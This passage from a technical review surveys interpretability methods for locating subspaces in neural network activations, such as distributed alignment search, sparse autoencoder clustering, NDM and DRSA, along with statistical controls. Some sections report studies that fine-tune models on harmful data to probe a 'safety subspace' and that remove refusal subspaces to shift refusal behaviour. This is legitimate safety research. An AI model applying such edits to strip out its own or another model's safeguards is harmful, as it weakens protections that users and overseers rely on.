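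| Weight change applied | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Part in the candidate subspace | 26% | 2.61 |
| Part in a random subspace | 25% | 2.15 |
| All of it | 30% | 3.41 |

The candidate subspace kept 60 per cent of the gain in maths accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for a random subspace. It kept 52 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 25 per cent for the random one. In this model, the candidate subspace therefore had an advantage for both, but a larger one for harmful behaviour than for maths.

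Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of maths and harmful data, then deleted the part of the resulting weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. When they compared weight changes by overlap score, the harmful change and the alignment change were never the most similar pair.

For activations, they only compared how much the subspaces overlapped. They ran the models on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text. The subspaces for the two harmful datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths subspace. This is weak evidence against a safety subspace, because the leading directions reflect everything that varies among the prompts, and a safety direction with little variance would hardly affect the measured overlap.

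Ponkshe and colleagues argue against the claim that a stable, low-dimensional linear subspace encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting what else the model has learned. Their study is compatible with earlier findings that a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, which is a weaker claim. It also leaves open whether safety has a nonlinear representation.

### Learning which subspace to patch

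Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a subspace from the effects of patching it. The analyst first states a causal model, a simple program that might describe what the network computes. The search then has five steps.

1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a location in the network and a dimension *k*.
2. Take two inputs, and use the causal model to predict the output for the first if the variable had its value from the second.
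3. Patch a *k*-dimensional subspace from the second input into the first, and compare the network's output with the prediction.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to bring the two closer, without changing the network's weights, and repeat with many pairs.
5. On new pairs, count how often the patched output matches the prediction. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. Their causal model has variables for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should therefore produce December. They trained a separate subspace for each task, with up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays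 and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition.

The four tasks gave very similar results. In the three cyclic tasks, patching either the starting point or the number to add was more than 95 per cent accurate just before the MLP (a block of ordinary neurons) in layer 18. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while accuracy for the answer reached 100 per cent. This suggests that the MLP combines the starting point and the number to add.

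The subspaces for the same variable in different tasks also overlapped most in similar layers. Overlap alone is modest evidence of a shared mechanism, since two random 8-dimensional subspaces of this model's 4,096-dimensional activations have an expected overlap of only 0.002. Patching between tasks is a stronger test. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should give February, because 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18, patches from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in every cyclic task.

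In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting outputs like 114 as correct, patches from month problems gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time and never produced the name of a month. Month problems with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but patching from them produced different numbers, so at this point the model represented the sum and not yet the month. Feucht and colleagues patched the combined subspaces of both tasks, so the result shows that the tasks share a code, but not that they share every direction.

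The experiment also illustrates why visible geometry can mislead. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama arranges the months in a circle where the month's name appears in the question. At the last word, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The circle at the month's name therefore doesn't establish that Llama adds by moving around it.

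### Dormant pathways

Patching can produce the predicted output through a subspace that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third. Patching the component along (1, 1, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as predicted, even though the third unit hasn't changed.

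| Patched subspace | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Plane of the first and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The halfway direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The inputs differ along it by 4/√2, entirely because of the first unit. Moving the activations that far along the direction adds 2 to both units, and the change to the second unit raises the output by 4. The patch therefore uses variation that the network ignores to activate a dormant pathway, and the output is exactly what we would expect if the direction encoded *x*.

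Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which John gives something to Mary, after an opening that mentions both names. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching all of these neurons increased it by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent.

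Makelov and colleagues got very different results in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Patching along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Patching the whole state reduced the preference by 123.6 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the most relevant later components ignore, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent. They regard this direction as faithful to the model's computation, and they recommend searching for directions in bottlenecks like the residual stream and confirming the result with other experiments.

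Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the deletion test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, patching the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Deleting the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector gives only 1.8. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this one has length 0.45. Patching along the rescaled vector gives 5, so the third unit passes the test, contrary to their statement that rescaling would make the failure worse.

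But the halfway direction also passes. The copying network has only one output, so the deletion turns every direction that affects the output into a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Patching along (0, 2, 1) always gives 5, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size still matters because three such components together could change the answer.

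The deeper disagreement is about what counts as using a subspace. In the copying network, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, which exactly cancels the effect of the halfway direction. One could say that the plane of the first two units contains two signals that cancel, or that it contains none. Wu and colleagues consider such directions a real part of distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would make the halfway direction look natural, but they doubt that real networks contain many signals that cancel so precisely. They also found effective directions in GPT-2 after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned.

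### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same location, which involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs' activations, and let *w* hold the change in the output per unit change in each activation. For small changes, patching along a direction *v* of length one changes the output by

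effect(*v*) = (*w*ᵀ*v*)(*v*ᵀΔ).

The effects of patching each direction in a complete perpendicular set add up to *w*ᵀΔ, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions combined move the output the opposite way. For one pair of inputs, the largest effect of patching any single direction is (*w*ᵀΔ + ‖*w*‖‖Δ‖)/2.

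The formulas are exact for the copying network because it is linear. With *w* = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), patching the whole layer raises the output by 4, but patching only the single direction with the largest effect raises it by 8.3. A search that maximizes the effect would choose that direction and produce an output of 9.3, although neither input gives more than 5.

The usual training objective for DAS, cross-entropy, behaves much like this. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it in fourteen language models at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as changing the input. On almost all tasks, the learned direction had a larger effect than changing the input. In a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of changing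 the input. Deeper inside the networks, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most locations, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

These results undermine ranking methods by the size of their effects. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it isolates the relevant feature better. In GPT-2, patching the MLP direction had the opposite effect to patching every neuron, so full patching accounts for none of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction exceeded full patching by much less, with an effect of 140.7 per cent against 123.6 per cent.

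The comparison doesn't fully resolve the dispute, because a dormant pathway doesn't always produce an excess. In the copying network, patching the halfway direction raises the output by 4, the same as patching the whole layer. The result looks suspicious only when compared with patching the plane that contains the direction, which has no effect.

### Activations outside the normal range

Interventions often create activations that the network never produces by itself. Patching {*a*, *b*} in the five-unit layer gave (−1, −1, 2, 0, 1), but *c* equals *a* + *b* on every real image. This is unavoidable to some degree in a redundant layer, because the test has to separate quantities that normally vary together.

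Grant and colleagues examined three common interventions: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differ from one another. This is harmless for many purposes if the deviation doesn't affect later layers, but otherwise it can lead to wrong conclusions.

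One example has two classes, A and B, and three hidden units that are zero unless their input is high enough. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit but never the third, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs makes the network answer A, as intended, but only by activating the third unit. An analyst who checked only the output would wrongly conclude that they had found how the network recognises class A.

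The same intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered input produces a third answer, C, when a separate context value exceeds 0.75, although this value would normally have to reach 1. An analyst can therefore establish a double dissociation only for the contexts they tested.

The size of an intervention also affects how much it shows about ordinary computation. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama by rewriting the features that encode the sum, they had to make those features ten times larger than normal. This steering is therefore weaker evidence than their patches between tasks, which used values the model had produced itself.

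As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for moving patched activations away from the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departure from the natural distribution without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, the departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007 when they trained on a version of the penalty alone. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, and the learned subspaces transferred better to classes left out of training. A smaller departure makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them, so they also recommend reporting its size and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

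## Finding subspaces when no feature sets are given

The tests so far compare feature sets chosen in advance or look for a property the analyst knows how to vary. In a large model, nobody has a full list of the properties a layer represents. Shai and colleagues, who knew the factors behind their synthetic data, conclude that finding such subspaces without supervision will require new tools.

Correlations alone can't identify the right subspaces. Whitened activations vary equally in every direction, so every division of them into orthogonal subspaces gives uncorrelated scores. In the five-unit layer, *s* and *t* are uncorrelated, and so are *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*. If the activations follow a normal distribution, uncorrelated scores are also independent, so testing for independence can't identify the right division either. Every method therefore adds an assumption about what a natural subspace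 looks like, and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

An early approach clustered whole units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for matching groups of units in image networks trained from different random starting points. They used spectral clustering, which treats each unit as a node in a graph, links units by how strongly they correlate, and groups them using the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links. They found that different networks shared some low-dimensional subspaces, although the individual units spanning them differed. But clustering units can't separate quantities that the units mix. In the five-unit layer, *a* and *b* each have a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with *c* and *d*, so clustering puts these four units in one group and *e* in another, without separating *s* from *t*.

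### Clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains directions that mix units, so clustering these directions can find subspaces that clustering units would miss. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) uses this approach to look for concepts that need more than one dimension. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts (as might be possible for latitude and longitude) or into parts that are never active together (such as different breeds of dog). A circle representing the days of the week is irreducible because its two coordinates are usually active together and depend on each other.

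Their method links dictionary directions whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. They also tried spectral clustering. The method then rebuilds the activations from each cluster separately, runs PCA on the result, and tests the planes spanned by neighbouring components. One test finds the rotation of the plane that minimises the mutual information between its two axes. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero only if they are independent. The other test finds the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band. An irreducible feature has high mutual information at every rotation and few points in any band.

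Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When Engels and colleagues combined the two tests differently, months fell to 105th. They also used a weekday plane found by clustering in layer 8 of Mistral 7B to change the starting day in questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" This made the model prefer the new answer by an average of 2.01 logits (the model's raw output scores), compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to that layer using labels. Two layers earlier, the plane found by clustering still produced a preference of 2.32 logits, while the plane fitted using labels had almost no effect.

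Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether they need more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering misses them. The clustering can miss them if its similarity threshold is poorly chosen. If a dictionary had one direction for each day of the week, evenly spaced around a flat circle, neighbouring directions would have a cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.87 for the twelve months. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the months together but split the week into seven directions.

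### Learning groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to spread a multi-dimensional concept over many directions. If only one direction can be active at a time, reconstructing every point on a circle to within 5 per cent of its radius takes 32 directions, and 1 per cent takes 158. Two directions are enough if both can be active together. But even then, adding directions can lower a common sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute activations. For the point (1, 1), the penalty is 2 with two perpendicular axes and √2 with a single diagonal direction.

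*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an autoencoder may use many directions to cover one feature, leaving fewer for rarer features. A concept can also activate different, overlapping sets of directions from one input to the next, which *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) calls dilution.

Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with small groups of directions. They limit how many groups can be active, but the coordinates within an active group can vary freely. A further penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions in each group. For GPT-2, they trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. They picked the group that best detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and used its coordinates to predict which member was present. Accuracy averaged 86.2 per cent over ten families, compared with 68.9 per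 cent for up to six directions from the best ordinary autoencoder. But the groups rebuilt the activations slightly less well and were harder to describe in words.

In Mistral 7B, removing the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, and removing the weekday group's subspace lowered the probability of a weekday from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent. Removing the subspace of a group for a different concept changed these probabilities by less than two percentage points.

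Similar methods work on images. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that grouped directions describe vision model activations more compactly than single ones, and that the recovered concepts typically have two to four dimensions. *Guided Group Featurizers* adds labelled objects during training to help each group capture a whole concept.

### Minimising the distance between neighbours

Huang and Hahn divide an entire layer into orthogonal subspaces using only its activations. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), is based on the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word in a text can't be both "the" and "under". Features from different groups, such as the previous word and the topic, can occur together. In their toy network, training gave each group its own orthogonal subspace.

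Huang and Hahn liken these groups to the irreducible features of Engels and colleagues, but the definitions conflict. Engels and colleagues define a set of alternatives as reducible if each has its own direction, because the alternatives are never active together. NDM is designed not to split such a set.

The distance between neighbouring points can help identify a subspace that holds one group of features. If a plane contains three mutually exclusive features, each with its own direction, every input lies on one of three lines in that plane. In a plane that combines dimensions from different groups, points spread across the whole plane, so their nearest neighbours are further away. With 10,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.00005 on a line of length 1 and 0.005 in a square of side 1.

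The method works as follows.

1. Start with an orthogonal matrix *R* and divide the rotated coordinates *Rh* into small blocks of equal size.
2. In each block, find every input's nearest neighbour among a large sample of other inputs.
3. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, keeping *R* orthogonal.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by their combined dimension. Merge pairs that exceed a threshold, and continue training.
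5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

In symbols, the third step minimises

(1/*N*) Σₙ Σₛ ‖*ĥ*ₙ,ₛ − *ĥ*ₙ\*,ₛ‖,

where *ĥ*ₙ,ₛ is the part of input *n*'s rotated activations in block *s*, and *n*\* is its nearest neighbour in that block.

Huang and Hahn also justify this objective through total correlation, which is the sum of the blocks' entropies minus the entropy of the whole layer. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and total correlation is zero only when all the blocks are independent. Rotation doesn't change the whole layer's entropy, and closer neighbours indicate lower entropy within the blocks, so bringing neighbours closer should make the blocks less dependent. The argument is only heuristic because entropy depends on the logarithm of the distances, while NDM uses the distances themselves and so gives more weight to blocks with widely spread activations.

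In the toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, each group of 20 features occupied five dimensions. NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and finished with two six-dimensional ones, each containing one group. It couldn't return two blocks of five, because it must assign every dimension and blocks grow only by merging. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, or 400 in 64, NDM nearly separated the groups, but the rotation sometimes got stuck with more than one group in a block.

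### The GPT-2 test suite

The true subspaces of a language model are unknown, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 Small passes information between layers. The first is the task from the previous section in which John gives something to Mary. In the second, the model should complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Five tests cover the previous word, the position of the repeated name at two points in the network, the repeated name itself, and the starting year.

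In each test, they patched one subspace at a time and measured the effect on the output. If a single subspace holds the information, it should account for most of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2*S* Σᵢ Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the effect of patching subspace *i* and *S* is the number of subspaces. The score is 0 if all the effects are equal and (*S* − 1)/*S* if only one subspace has any effect. In the year test, patching one of 13 subspaces lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and the next largest effect was 5.4 points. The score was 0.72, above the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory.

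A division could score well by putting most of the layer into one large subspace, or most of the variance into a small one. The score was therefore also calculated after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. The table gives the averages over all three versions and all five tests.

| Division of the layer | Average score |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
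| "Feature" (clustered autoencoder directions) | 0.56 |
| PCA, largest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| PCA, smallest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original axes | 0.21 |

The "Feature" baseline adapts Engels and colleagues' method to divide the whole layer into subspaces. It rebuilds the activations from one cluster of autoencoder directions at a time, removes any part that lies in subspaces already chosen, and keeps the strongest remaining directions as a new subspace.

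Huang and Hahn chose the settings for both NDM and this baseline by their scores on the test suite, so both figures are probably too high. The ranking seems fairly reliable, since 22 of the 24 NDM settings scored above the best of the 13 baseline settings. The size of NDM's advantage is less certain, because the scores of its two best settings fell from 0.71 to about 0.60 when activations were collected on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile.

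They also inspected the subspaces by finding inputs with similar activations in each one. After the model's fifth layer, separate subspaces corresponded to the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. Two of the 11 subspaces found there and four of the 13 found after the tenth layer had no clear interpretation.

### Applying NDM to larger models

Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts contained the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by an unfinished sentence about which prize he won. The model could complete it by copying "Literature" from the prompt or by recalling "Physics".

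Before patching, Qwen gave the answer from the text about 60 per cent of the time. Huang and Hahn patched a 256-dimensional subspace with activations from a prompt in which an invented name replaced both mentions of the winner, so the model had nothing to recall. Qwen then always gave the answer from the text. When they replaced only the first mention, which broke the link to the false statement, patching the same subspace did not change how often the model recalled the real answer. Patching a 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying from the text. In Gemma, too, some subspaces had a strong effect in one test and a negligible effect in the other. With the PCA, random and original axes, a larger effect in one test tended to come with a larger effect in the other.

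This is a double dissociation, but Huang and Hahn again selected the settings that gave the best result. They also caution that nobody has traced the circuits for this task, so the subspaces may carry signals that help route the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

The method's blocks of at least 32 dimensions are too coarse for variables with few values, such as sentiment, and its rotation may need more training than was feasible. The paper also gives the assumption of strong orthogonality as a possible reason why some subspaces were hard to interpret.

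### Dividing a layer by its contribution to a prediction

NDM doesn't use the network's output, so it may separate patterns that later layers ignore. Chormai and colleagues look for subspaces that contribute to a chosen output, such as an image network's score for "basketball". Let *h* be the activations and let *c* measure how strongly the output responds to each unit. In the simplest case, *c* is the gradient. The relevance of a subspace with orthonormal basis *U* is

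(*U*ᵀ*h*)ᵀ(*U*ᵀ*c*).

Principal relevant component analysis finds the subspace with the greatest average relevance, which is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of *hc*ᵀ + *ch*ᵀ. A direction perpendicular to *c* has no relevance, even if the activations vary a lot along it. If *c* equals *h*, the method is the same as PCA without centring.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several orthogonal subspaces at once. It ignores negative relevance and takes the root mean square of each subspace's relevance over the inputs, which rewards strong relevance on a few inputs. A relevance of 8 on one input and 0 on three others gives 4, while a relevance of 2 on all four gives 2. DRSA then averages the square roots of the subspaces' values and squares the result, which favours subspaces with similar values. Two subspaces with values of 4 and 4 score 4,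 and two with values of 8 and 0 score 2. For "basketball" in VGG16, the four subspaces responded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

To evaluate the method, Chormai and colleagues removed patches of an image in the order given by the four subspaces and recorded how quickly the network's output fell. Lower scores are better. In one VGG16 network, DRSA scored 2.81, random subspaces scored 4.07, and a version of DRSA that used *h* in place of *c* scored 3.20. Most of the improvement over random subspaces therefore came from the activations alone. In a newer network, DRSA and the *h* version tied. Subspaces do better on this test when they capture evidence from different parts of the image, but their scores may still be dependent.

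High relevance can also be misleading. The formula for relevance has the same form as the one for the effect of patching a single direction, so one direction can have more relevance than the whole layer, as can happen with patching.

### Penalising dependence between labelled subspaces

Labels can identify subspaces even when the analyst doesn't know which units or directions carry them. Su, Knowles and Rabadan (2024), in *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis*, find one subspace for each set of labels. If *Z*ⱼ holds the scores in subspace *j* and *Y*ⱼ the corresponding labels, their method maximises

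Σⱼ *D*(*Z*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ) − λ Σᵢ<ⱼ *D*(*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ),

where *D* measures dependence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of *Z*ᵢᵀ*Z*ⱼ, the same quantity that forms the numerator of CKA. A penalty of zero makes the scores uncorrelated but, as with *s* and *s*², not necessarily independent. A stricter version detects nonlinear dependence, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of inputs instead of the square.

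Su and colleagues tested the method on simulated and biomedical data, not on neural networks. In 9,725 tumour samples, they looked for one subspace that followed the patient's age and another that followed cancer type. Adding the penalty lowered the strongest correlation between the cancer subspace and age from 0.23 to 0.10, without weakening the age subspace's correlation with age.

In a data set of breast tumours, one subspace followed the size of the cell nuclei and the other their symmetry. Both separated malignant from benign tumours without a penalty, but adding one lowered the symmetry subspace's silhouette score for this distinction from 0.41 to 0.03. Su and colleagues consider this correct because the original symmetry measurements scored only 0.09. But the penalty would discourage shared information even if both properties were diagnostic, so finding independent subspaces with this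 method is not evidence that the factors were independent in the data.

### Clustering inputs by subspace

Sparse subspace clustering groups inputs instead of features. It assumes that each input lies in one of several subspaces, and that inputs from the same subspace can therefore rebuild one another. For each input *x*ᵢ, it finds weights that satisfy

*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, with *c*ᵢᵢ = 0,

and have the smallest possible sum of absolute values. The condition *c*ᵢᵢ = 0 stops an input from rebuilding itself. Real data are noisy, so practical versions allow some error. The strength of the link between inputs *i* and *j* is |*c*ᵢⱼ| + |*c*ⱼᵢ|, and clustering the resulting graph gives the groups.

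Saini and colleagues applied this to image classifiers and found that links between images of the same class were stronger in deeper layers. This suggests that later layers move classes towards separate subspaces, but it doesn't identify different kinds of information within an image.

The five-unit layer shows why. Each of its eight images has non-zero values of *s*, *t* and *u*, so no image lies in a subspace for one quantity alone. The simplest way to rebuild image 1 is to multiply image 8, its exact opposite, by −1. Every other image also has an opposite, so the method finds four lines, none of which corresponds to *s*, *t* or *u*.

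### When the assumptions fail

| Method | Orthogonal subspaces | Other main assumption | Labels | Subspace sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered autoencoder directions | approximately | a concept's directions are similar | none | depend on the clustering settings |
| Grouped autoencoder directions | not required | few concepts are active at once | none | maximum set in advance |
| NDM | required | subspaces are nearly independent | none | found by merging blocks |
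| DRSA | required | each subspace is highly relevant to some inputs | an output to explain | set in advance |
| Supervised independent subspace PCA | not required | scores are uncorrelated | one set per subspace | set in advance |
| Sparse subspace clustering | not required | each input lies in one subspace | none | found from the data |

Requiring orthogonality can make a correct division impossible. For example, a layer might have two units with values *s* and *s* + *t*, where *s* and *t* are independent. Changes in *s* and *t* move the activations along directions 45° apart, so no rotation can put them on separate axes. Unless *s* and *t* are normally distributed, the scores along any two perpendicular directions will be dependent, and NDM will either merge *s* and *t* into one subspace or leave them mixed across separate ones. Whitening the activations first would make the two directions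 perpendicular but could amplify noise. Even in Huang and Hahn's toy network, the groups were less strictly orthogonal when each was inactive 75 per cent of the time, so the assumption may be least reliable for concepts that rarely occur.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) measured the effect of this restriction. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and used the task labels to find a separate subspace for each of two tasks. They then deleted each subspace in turn and scored the double dissociation. In networks with tanh units, the score was 0.00 for sets of whole units, 0.37 for orthogonal subspaces and 0.47 when the subspaces could be at other angles. In networks with softplus units, the scores were 0.59, 0.73 and 0.70. The least restricted search includes every orthogonal division, so its slightly lower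 score in the softplus networks must reflect imperfect training or overfitting. Part of its gain in the tanh networks could also be noise.

Because NDM assumes independence, it could merge subspaces that the network keeps separate. Huang and Hahn expect it to merge the subspaces for a city's country and continent, because the country largely determines the continent. Yet the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept correlated factors in orthogonal subspaces.

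Choosing the wrong subspace size can split a concept across subspaces or combine several concepts in one. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their groups from six directions to two, the share of a concept's representation that leaked into other groups rose from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent. DRSA will divide a layer into four equal subspaces even if the network relies on only one kind of evidence.

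## Controls that apply to every method

A similarity score between two feature sets means little by itself, whether an analyst chose the sets or an algorithm found them. A score of 0.6 may be high or low for the layer being studied. It may come from units that belong to both sets, or it may be below 1 only because the data used to choose the sets were noisy. Each possibility has its own check, which applies to any similarity measure.

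### Random sets of the same size

Suppose every unit in a layer has a variance of 1 and every pair of units has a correlation of *r*. Take two sets of *p* units with no unit in common, and average the activations within each set. The covariance of the two averages is *r*, and the variance of each is (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*)/*p*, so their correlation is

*pr*/(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*).

Averaging many units cancels what is particular to each and keeps what they share, so even a weak common signal dominates the average of a large set. Psychologists describe this effect with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable a test becomes when it has more questions.

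| Correlation between units | 10 units per set | 100 units per set | 700 units per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.917 | 0.987 |
| *r* = 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.503 | 0.876 |

In this layer, the first principal component of each set is proportional to the set's average, so the table also gives the correlations between first components. With 700 units per set and *r* = 0.01, a correlation of 0.9 is unremarkable, while 0.6 is low enough to suggest that the two sets vary with different signals.

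The baseline depends on the measure as well as the layer. For the same two sets of 700 units, centred kernel alignment (CKA) is *pr*²/(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*²), which is 0.876 for *r* = 0.1 but only 0.065 for *r* = 0.01. In real layers, correlations vary in size and sign, so the practical way to find the baseline is to compute the measure for many random pairs of sets. Nanda and colleagues did this with CKA for the penultimate layer of a ResNet50. Two random sets, each with 20 per cent of the units, scored about 0.8. When the network had been trained to resist misleading images, sets with 10 per cent of the units were enough to reach that score.

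Shuffling the input rows of one table gives the score expected if the two sets of units were unrelated, while random sets give the score expected of any two groups of units in the layer. A score can be far above the shuffled baseline and still below the random-set baseline, which would mean that the two sets are related, but less closely than most pairs of groups in the layer.

The random sets have to match the real ones in size. *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) found that small random samples of units from VGG16 layers gave much lower similarity scores than whole layers. Samples needed about 2,000 units to come close to the full score.

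Random controls should also be the same kind of object as the subspaces they are compared with. Nanda and colleagues found that a classifier trained on random units did significantly better than one trained on the same number of random directions, so random directions are too weak a baseline for sets of whole units. The random planes that Sharma and colleagues used as a control for their interventions have a similar weakness. Removing a category's plane had 147 to 319 times the effect of removing a random one, but a random plane in a layer of about 4,000 dimensions holds on average only about 0.05 per cent of an activation's squared length. Planes drawn from the layer's leading principal components would be a harder test.

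Selection may also favour certain units, such as those with high variance, regardless of the target. To control for this, an analyst can run the whole selection procedure on shuffled targets, which gives sets that reflect the procedure's bias but have no real relation to the target.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows why comparing results with random sets is useful. The study identified six of the 16 attention heads (components that move information between parts of the input) in a particle-physics network as a circuit. With the other heads masked, the network scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 did at least as well, while some others scored below 0.65. The circuit is therefore better than most sets, but its high score alone is weak evidence that it is special. There are only 8,008 possible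 sets of six heads, so all of them could be tested.

### Units that belong to both sets

Two random sets of *m* and *n* units from a layer of *d* units share *mn*/*d* units on average. For two sets of 700 from a layer of 4,096, that is about 120. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of shared units divided by the sum of the two set sizes, which here is 0.17. If two chosen sets of this size have a Dice coefficient of 0.17, they overlap no more than expected by chance.

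Recomputing the similarity without the shared units tests whether those units alone produce it. If all the units are uncorrelated, the averages of two random sets of 700 units that share 120 have a correlation of 120/700, or 0.17. Removing the shared units reduces this correlation to zero. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.01, the correlation between the averages is 0.90 with the shared units and 0.85 without them, so nearly all of the similarity comes from redundancy across the layer. Removing the shared units also requires recomputing the baseline, because each set then has 580 units instead of 700.

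Removing shared units doesn't remove near-copies. Two units with a correlation of 0.999 count as different units, although they carry almost the same information.

Subspaces made of mixed directions may have no whole units to remove, but an analyst can remove the directions they share. Sharma and colleagues computed the principal angles between two refusal subspaces, counted pairs of directions less than 60° apart as shared, and averaged each pair into a single direction. Removing these shared directions changed the model's preference for refusing in both categories, while removing what was left of either subspace often had a more specific or one-sided effect. This suggests that the shared directions account for at least part of the cross-effect, though the 60° limit is arbitrary.

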